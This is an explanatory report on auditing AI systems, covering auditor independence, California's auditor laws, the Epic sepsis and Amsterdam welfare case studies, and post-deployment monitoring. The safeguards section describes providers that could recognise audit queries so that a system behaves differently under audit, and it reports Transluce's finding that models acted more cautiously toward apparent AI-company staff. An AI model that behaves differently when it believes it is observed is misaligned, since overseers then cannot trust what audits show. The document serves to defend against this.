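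The proposal's most transferable recommendation is that every report should state its level, what the auditor left out and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditing standards already allow. A retailer could then tell a three-week test from a long investigation, even if the developer advertised both as "independently audited".

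### Safeguards against a misleading result

A provider that can recognise an auditor's queries could pass an audit with a system that behaves differently in use. Auditors have several ways to make this harder and to detect it.

The auditor should draw the samples. If the developer chooses 500 past applications, the auditor can't know what the others would have shown. It is better for the auditor to get a complete list of applications, check its length against another record, such as the retailer's count of applicants, and pick 500 at random.

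An auditor that supplies the questions can hide the ones that matter among many others. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the provider must first answer a large set of questions. A cryptographic method then lets the auditor retrieve the answers it wants without revealing which ones they are. A dishonest provider would have to falsify far more answers to hide the same amount of unfairness, which makes it easier to catch. The method requires no change to the model, but the auditor or regulator must be able to insist that the provider take part.

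The auditor also needs a fixed record of the version it examined, including the model, instructions, filters and settings. For files, it can store a digital fingerprint, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer rents its language model from another company and never holds the file, the auditor can instead compare patterns in the answers from the tested system and the one in use. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of comparison from level 2 upwards.

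Unannounced checks help because nobody can prepare for them. At level 4, they would include building inspections and staff interviews at short notice. The retailer's auditor could do something much cheaper, such as submitting a few invented applications at random times during the year and comparing their scores with those from the main audit.

These checks can be useful even when the provider is honest. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, gave leading models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to be more cautious with users who seemed to work for AI companies, although the effects were small on average. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt warns that random samples of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen, so auditors still need planned tests.

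Logs need protection because they often belong to the company under audit. Each evening, the developer could send a fingerprint of that day's log to an outside organisation. If someone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprint. The fingerprint can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, so the auditor should also compare some entries with other evidence, such as emails to applicants. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for employees to report concealment, since staff may know about records that never reached the log.

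### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most commercial audits, the organization being audited chooses and pays the auditor. This can cause problems even when the fee does not depend on the result. An auditor who writes a harsh report may expect to lose next year's contract, and one who tests advanced models may also lose early access to the next model. This pressure can influence honest auditors without anyone mentioning it.

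A lack of independence can affect an auditor's small decisions as much as the final verdict. Gerchick and colleagues discuss the concern of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that give the most favourable figures. For example, an auditor of a hiring tool might have good arguments for using either last year's applications or the last two years', and choose the period with the better impact ratios. Requiring the auditor to commit to a period before seeing any results would make this much harder.

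Working closely with a company can weaken independence too. After Anthropic proposed embedding outside evaluators in its offices, Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks may find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". The long conversations with staff that auditors need most also create these friendships. Rotating the people who do the work would reduce the risk, but it would mean repeatedly training newcomers.

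Financial auditing has long had the same conflict. Brundage and colleagues argue that competition for clients led some financial auditors to rubber-stamp accounts before the 2008 crisis. The United States had already created a public overseer for auditors of listed companies after Enron collapsed in 2001, so oversight alone was evidently not enough. Other common rules limit how much an audit firm can earn from one client, often to 10% or 15% of its annual fees, and which consulting services it can sell to companies it audits. A fee limit would be hard to apply to audits of the most advanced AI, because there are so few potential clients.

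Auditors can also influence the rules that govern audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* recounts that founders of the firms now called Deloitte and PwC helped write a British railway law of 1868. The law required a form of bookkeeping in which their firms specialised, and the firms became major railway auditors. The big accounting firms have since supported many laws that require audits while fiercely resisting laws on how to do them. When audit firms call for mandatory AI audits, legislators should ask whether those firms would also accept rules on methods and publication.

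New York's market for bias audits already seems concentrated. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* cites an unnamed 2025 academic study in which Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced about 20% of the published audit reports and BABL AI about 16%, so these three firms would account for more than half. These are shares of the reports that researchers could find, and the shares of all audits may differ. A firm with many clients depends less on any one of them, but if a leading firm uses a weak method, it will affect a large part of the public record.

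Brundage and colleagues propose several rules for AI auditors:

- A public register would list auditors' financial and advisory ties to the companies they audit.
- People moving between an audit firm and an audited company, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period.
- A lead auditor could not own shares directly in the company, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs.
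- Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for an accommodating auditor.

Conflict-of-interest rules allow some flexibility because many of the best-qualified people have worked for the leading AI companies or own shares in them. A recent employee could do a narrow technical task, for example, but not lead the audit. Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt, but it alerts readers to a conflict without removing it.

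Changing who pays would go further. Money could come instead from insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator. At levels 3 and 4, Brundage and colleagues would not let the auditee pay. They don't recommend any one alternative, because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

Every developer of hiring tools could pay a fee into a pool, based on its sales. The regulator would assign each developer an auditor from an approved list and pay the auditor from the pool, so an auditor would not lose its next job for writing a harsh report. The auditor would depend on the regulator instead, which could be a problem if the regulator wanted to avoid controversy. Someone would also have to decide how much work each audit needed. Assignment fits best where the law already requires an audit, as Illinois's new law does for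 developers of the most advanced models. A developer that volunteers for testing could withdraw if it disliked the auditor.

Insurers have a direct interest in knowing how likely a system is to cause expensive harm. Having them pay for audits could work well for tools that might injure people, but less well for hiring tools. Most applicants who lose an interview because of their name never find out and never make a claim, so an insurer may have little reason to pay for a thorough search for bias.

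### California's two laws

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and both let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A designated organisation may charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The text still sets no minimum experience requirement, one of the industry's complaints, though the agency could add one.

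No company has to use a designated organisation, though earlier versions of the bill offered a strong reason to do so. The first would have given developers of certified systems a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later one would have had courts presume that those developers had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit that meets a recognised standard counts only as relevant evidence. This weakens the incentive to volunteer, but it also stops developers from buying legal protection from auditors they choose.

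Designated organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence. They may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details from the reports, but must describe what they removed and why. The reports give outsiders some chance to judge the auditors, which New York's law does not provide.

AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. According to the enacted text published by CalMatters, from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That definition would probably not include a voluntary test of how accurately the hiring tool summarises résumés.

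To register, auditors must list their certifications, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. They don't have to pass an exam or hold any particular qualification. The law requires them to assign people with the necessary skills to each audit, but it doesn't tell the agency to check this in advance. The state must also say prominently that registration is not an endorsement. The register will therefore show who does this work and where to complain about them, but it won't show which auditors are good.

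The rules on reports are more demanding. An auditor must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access it had, and keep the supporting documents for ten years. But only the auditee has a right to receive the report, so a job applicant may never learn about those gaps.

Legislators weakened the bill's rule on auditors taking jobs with auditees before they passed it. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) preserves the March 2026 version, which barred auditors from accepting a job with an auditee for twelve months after completing an audit. The final law bars a person from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only "while participating in the audit". Someone who finishes auditing the hiring tool on a Friday could therefore apply to its developer on Monday. An auditor who hopes for that job could soften the findings, even if nobody discussed it before the report was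 complete.

The law also restricts auditing a former employer, but less than the March version did. That version barred any auditor whom the auditee had employed in the previous twelve months. The final law bars only those whose job there gave them a substantial role in the subject of the audit. This change is easier to defend, since a developer's former receptionist, for example, probably has no earlier work on its hiring tool to protect. The law also bars auditors from checking systems or procedures that they helped to design or run.

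The law treats licensed accountants and their firms differently. They must still register, but they count as meeting its independence requirements if they follow their profession's rules, and its reporting requirements if their reports also cover the required subjects. If the agency finds a violation, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The professional rules, which CalMatters lists, cover independence and competence, but an accounting licence doesn't show that someone can test a language model. The exemption also gives established firms an advantage. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes a possible future in which these firms take over the market by buying smaller AI testing companies.

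### Certifying organisations or people

ISO/IEC 42006 applies to certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, a narrower group than California's register covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, note that the standard requires these certifiers to be impartial. An accreditor can check a certifier against such a standard, whereas California's register relies mostly on what auditors write about themselves. Singapore's published criteria for accrediting testers don't mention conflicts of interest. Even a certifier that meets ISO/IEC 42006 may have no experience of testing hiring tools for bias, because its main task is to examine how organizations manage AI.

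In Britain, much of the discussion is about turning assurance into a profession, with training, codes of conduct and qualifications for individuals. The Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT interviewed 15 people who work in or know the field. They broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each, and about who should award certificates. Some feared that standards would narrow the work to whatever the standards cover.

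The two organisations recommend modular certificates, so that someone could qualify to assess AI in finance without claiming to understand social media. They also want government programmes to build the necessary skills. These are options for policymakers, and auditors cannot yet join such a scheme. The interviewees also warned that certification would not solve every problem. Modules are still sensible for the hiring tool, where an auditor may understand statistics well but know little about disability law.

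Qualifications are hard to set when people don't agree on what an auditor does. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents about AI audits that look beyond the model, and only 26 used the word "auditor" for anyone involved. Most of those 26 didn't explain the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. About two-thirds of the 58 described several kinds of people sharing the work, often without making clear who led it or was responsible for the conclusion. The researchers searched for documents in late 2024, so newer ones may be clearer.

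Sharing the work can improve an audit. One document in the review recommends that a radiologist and a data scientist together read every case in which a medical AI system failed. Neither could judge those cases as well alone. But one named person should sign the conclusion, so that a regulator or applicant knows whom to hold responsible. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved financial audits.

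Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. That would be difficult with so few specialists. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. Strict limits on former employees would shrink that group further, so a longer cooling-off period may have to wait until more people have trained as auditors.

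### Grading independence

Most rules treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading it from 0 to 3 on three scales. They designed the system for AI agents and for audits that use AI for some of the checking.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
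| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, tools and safeguards | The system itself, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, but some shared tools or hosting | The provider, since it keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the auditee hires and pays | A different company's model and tools | Nobody without detection, once an outside witness has a fingerprint of the logs |
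| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI component, or fixed rules that the auditor can run alone | Nobody without detection, since secure hardware also proves which software made the records |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Suppose a regulator appoints an auditor for the hiring tool. The auditor has an LLM judge score the tool's summaries, but the judge uses the same model as the tool, and the only evidence is the tool's own account of what it did. The grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the audit gets 0 despite the auditor's official status.

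Shared technology matters because two copies of a model are likely to miss the same faults. If the tool doesn't notice that a résumé mentions part-time work, a judge built on the same model may not notice either. Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, together they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven families of models were worth only about two, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. With the same correlation, even 100 judges would be worth only 2.2. A person or a simple program that rechecks the important cases could add more than another 91 models.

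They also calculate what this could mean for an audit by a company's own staff. They assume that an AI auditor from the same family as the audited agent catches only about 10% of the faults that the agent missed, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. The audit would then report about 6% of those faults, and none of the kinds that require better evidence or a separate system to find. An outside firm with different technology and protected records would report 77% to 90%. These percentages come from the assumptions rather than real audits, so they illustrate the argument but don't prove it.

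Taking the lowest grade prevents a company from using a strong point to hide a weak one, but it assumes that a 2 on one scale is worth about as much as a 2 on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that they chose to write the scales this way. They also warn that a well-protected record may be incomplete. For example, a log that can't be altered could still leave out every application that arrived while the system was down. They therefore want each important record to state what it covers and what it omits.

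A high grade does not guarantee that the auditor asked the right questions. The full system may also be more than the retailer needs, since Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a conventional audit sufficient for a model that only scores applications and leaves the decision to a person. The case for the full system would be stronger if the tool began rejecting applicants and booking interviews by itself. Even for the simpler tool, the auditor could easily state who paid for the audit, which AI models it used and who kept the logs. Under the proposal, an auditor that won't name the models it used can score at most 1 for shared technology.

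## Checking AI systems after deployment

An audit describes the version the auditor examined, under the conditions at the time. Singapore's accreditation terms state this explicitly, and New York requires employers to repeat their bias audits every year. But a tool built on a language model can change in less than a year. The retailer's hiring tool could pass an audit in January and behave differently by March without anyone at the retailer deciding to change it.

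### Why a valid result expires

The most obvious reason for a deployed system to change is a new model. Many developers rent their language model from another company and reach it through an endpoint, the online address where their software sends requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that providers may alter the model behind an endpoint, often without notice, to make it safer or cheaper to run.

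*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) examined how often models served through APIs change. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent a tiny request to each of 189 endpoints from ten providers and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the next token. They looked for sudden shifts between one set of 24 readings and the next, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints (about 15%). Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might therefore expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked two providers about the changes, both said they could not share details, and one, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

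The deployer can also change the system. The retailer might add a sentence to the tool's instructions, connect it to a new database or start using it for warehouse jobs. Even small edits matter. In earlier experiments, adding an employer's details or asking for a different form of answer could change a model's decisions.

Sometimes a system's users change while its software stays the same. If most applicants start writing their résumés with chatbots, a test on résumés that people wrote themselves is a poor measure of a hiring tool's current accuracy. Engineers call this kind of change in a system's inputs or performance "drift".

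People also change their behavior in response to the system's decisions. Once career advisers work out which phrases raise an application's score in a hiring tool, applicants will use those phrases whether or not they have the skills described. Recruiters who used to read low-scoring applications may stop after a few months of agreeing with the tool. Both changes make the hiring process worse, even though the tool still follows the same rules.

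### Epic's sepsis predictor

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to more than half of American hospitals, offers a tool that predicts each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study by University of Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63 across nearly 40,000 stays at the university's own medical centre, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The tool raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of sepsis patients, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

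The gap came largely from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. The gap doesn't necessarily mean the predictor had deteriorated, because the figure hospitals relied on had never measured what they needed the predictor to do.

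The Epic sepsis model's performance also depended on the hospital. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a follow-up study of more than 800,000 patient encounters, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside studies has ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other prediction tools also scored lower and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own.

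Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Epic trained it on a newer clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. The best evidence on it comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

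False alarms remain common. When Wong and colleagues set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had it, hardly more than in 2021, although the new version caught a much larger share of cases. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across health systems. A hospital that copied another's alert level could miss many more cases than it expected, so the researchers recommend that every hospital run its own test.

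Doctors' responses to the predictor could also have distorted the study's results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis used those orders as evidence of infection. An alert could therefore help produce the evidence that it was correct. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. The study did not examine whether the predictor saves lives.

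In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The good results from 2026 are not evidence of how well the old version scores patients at those organisations.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam spent years and hundreds of thousands of euros trying to build a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, published in 2025 by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes how the attempt failed.

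The model, called Smart Check, used 15 facts about an applicant, not including sex or ethnic background. It gave each application a score and sent those above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in each group.

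The first version failed that test. The city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts review the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality.

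The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among people whose applications had been in order. This removed almost all the gap between the two groups. However, full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the change widened that gap. In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, written before the pilot's results, the city listed the bias analysis among the advantages of the new approach.

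From June to August 2023, the adjusted model screened all new applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original problem. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations and make each more likely to find a problem, but the number rose and the share that found a problem barely changed. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot, and abandoned the project in autumn 2024.

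Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but the city's staff normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients, so the model probably flagged too many people. A higher cutoff could have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it because the pilot lasted only three months. The model had also fully replaced the old process, so the city had no current caseworker decisions to compare it with. Letting caseworkers screen a random share of applications during the pilot would have provided that comparison.

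### What to watch

A deployer can monitor the hiring tool in several ways, each of which misses something.

In a sampled review, people check a random selection of a system's outputs. For a hiring tool, the sample has to include rejected applicants, because a recruiter who reads only the shortlist will never see the good candidates the tool missed. Reviewers should also judge each application before they see its score, since a low score could influence them.

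Complaints and incident reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but few complaints may just mean that people don't know about the tool, as in New York. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of more than 250 participants in workshops run by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One participant warned that users ignore automatic feedback surveys unless they are unhappy. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, so their totals are hard to compare.

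The override rate is the share of the tool's recommendations that recruiters reverse. If it falls from 8% to 2%, the tool may have improved, or recruiters may have stopped reading the applications. The retailer could find out which by planting a few recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the recruiters catch, provided it corrects any they miss before anyone is affected.

If the tool becomes an agent that books interviews and sends emails, the retailer also needs to review its logs for unauthorised actions. Singapore's kit for testing agents includes monitoring as its last step. But the logs may be spread across several companies' systems, and someone has to combine them before anyone can follow what the agent did.

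### How quickly a weekly check finds a problem

Suppose the retailer reviews 200 randomly chosen outputs a week, and the tool normally makes mistakes in 2% of them. The retailer will find an average of four mistakes a week, but some weeks will have more by chance. If it raises an alarm at nine or more mistakes, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year.

If the error rate doubles to 4%, the average rises to eight mistakes, still one fewer than the number that triggers the alarm. Each week then has about a 41% chance of an alarm, so detection takes about two and a half weeks on average (1 ÷ 0.41). At 50,000 applicants a year, the tool would make about 47 extra mistakes in that time. The chance of four weeks passing without an alarm is 12%.

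The retailer can detect the change sooner by accepting more false alarms or checking more outputs:

| Outputs checked each week | Alarm level | Weeks with a false alarm | Weekly chance of an alarm if errors double | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 or more mistakes | 11% | 69% | 1.4 weeks |
| 200 | 9 or more mistakes | 2% | 41% | 2.5 weeks |
| 400 | 15 or more mistakes | 2% | 64% | 1.6 weeks |

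With an alarm level of seven, staff would have to investigate nearly six false alarms a year, and they may stop taking alarms seriously after the third or fourth. Checking 400 outputs a week instead of 200 avoids this but, at three minutes per output, doubles the work from 10 to 20 hours a week.

Smaller changes take much longer to find. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the original check has a 15% chance of raising an alarm each week, so detection takes almost seven weeks on average.

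An overall error rate can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of applicants want warehouse jobs, and the tool's error rate for them jumps from 2% to 20%. The overall rate rises only to 2.9%, so the alarm would take nearly eight weeks on average to go off. The random sample contains about ten warehouse applications a week, too few to be much use on their own. The retailer would do better to draw a separate, larger sample of them.

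### When to test again

Monitoring can show that something has changed, but it usually takes a new test to show what, and how badly. Rao and colleagues list the question of what should trigger a retest as still open. For the hiring tool, the retailer and developer could agree in advance to retest when:

- the developer replaces the language model or changes its settings
- the retailer changes the instructions, connects new data or uses the tool for a new kind of job
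- the mix of applicants moves outside an agreed range
- the weekly check raises an alarm, or someone confirms a serious complaint
- twelve months have passed since the last full test

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that the cost of repeatedly running specialised tests limits how many models and providers anyone can cover. A cheaper approach is to check often for any change and run the full test only when one appears. The paper's method sends every endpoint the same fixed set of prompts and looks for differences in the answers. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two words, because even a tiny change to the model can alter which one it chooses. In laboratory tests, it detected changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best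 method that uses only a model's answers.

The retailer could do something similar by scoring the same 100 invented résumés every night. If the scores suddenly changed, it could ask the developer why and pause automatic rejections until it had an answer. Stable scores would be weaker evidence, because the test would not detect a change in the applicants.

### Who does the monitoring

The deployer is in the best position to monitor the tool because it has the applications, the tool's scores and the recruiters' decisions. The Michigan study was possible because the university's medical centre used the predictor and held the patients' records. But the retailer has reasons not to monitor closely, since monitoring costs money and could produce evidence for a lawsuit. The developer can compare data from many customers and may spot a fault that each of them sees only once, but it depends on them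 to send the data.

Outside auditors have less to lose from finding a problem, but they usually visit once a year and see the records the company has kept. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who said third-party evaluations "are often one-off events". They also quote a question about how to set up lasting arrangements for continuous outside testing.

None of these people can measure accuracy without knowing the right answers, which they may learn late or never. The retailer needs several months to learn whether a new employee is any good, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. It never learns how the people it rejected would have done. Amsterdam had the same difficulty with applications that nobody investigated. Until the retailer has real outcomes, it has to rely on recruiters' judgements of a random sample, and those judgements may share the biases of the decisions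 used to train the tool.

### Europe's monitoring duty

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Under Article 72 of the Act, the provider, usually the developer, must write a monitoring plan, collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

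The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor an AI system as its instructions describe. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must also keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. An auditor who comes once a year could therefore find that half of the year's logs are gone. Keeping logs longer would help the auditor, but it would also leave applicants' personal data exposed for longer.

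In the version before the July 2026 amendments, *Article 43* of the Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", unless the provider planned and documented the change at the first assessment. *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture or a new purpose as examples. Replacing the hiring tool's language model would probably count if it could affect compliance. But developers of hiring tools carry out the new assessment themselves, and they can't assess a change they don't know about.

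The EU has postponed the sections of its AI Act that define high-risk systems and set deployers' duties, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The monitoring duty is in a different chapter, under Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a database of regulation, treats that duty as having applied since August 2026 to providers of AI in some regulated products. If that is correct, these providers have to monitor their systems two years before the rules that classify those systems as high-risk take effect.

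### Continuous monitoring from outside and its privacy cost

The hourly tracking of 189 endpoints shows that outsiders can monitor models continuously and cheaply. It also doesn't compromise anyone's privacy, because the researchers send their own prompts and never see users' data. But this method can only show that a model has probably changed. An outsider needs information about real applicants to learn whether the retailer's tool has begun to reject more women.

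Sharing the logs would provide it, but would also give another organisation thousands of people's work histories. Removing names doesn't solve the problem. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can be enough to identify someone. They also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. If the retailer reports only monthly totals for the whole company, applicants' privacy is fairly safe, but a fault at one warehouse may go unnoticed. If it reports weekly figures for each site by age, sex and ethnicity, some groups will contain only one person, who could then be identified.

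Bias monitoring also needs sensitive data that a company might otherwise never collect. The EU's 2026 amendments let providers and deployers of any AI system use such data, including ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect or correct serious bias, but they don't require anyone to look for it.

European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing applicants' records with journalists at Lighthouse Reports, so the journalists wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. This was slow, and the journalists had to trust the numbers they received. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results. A monitor could use the same arrangement every month if the tests ran automatically, though someone independent would still need to check occasionally that the company had used the right records.

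Brundage and colleagues describe two other routes for the most advanced AI companies. Auditors could work inside the company with at least as much access as its staff, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and the largest financial institutions. Alternatively, the company could install a data diode, a one-way link that would send out a small, agreed set of facts, such as whether a data centre was still running the audited model, but could not carry commands back in. The diode would reveal only what the two sides thought to include when they negotiated it, so an embedded auditor would see far more, including personal data.
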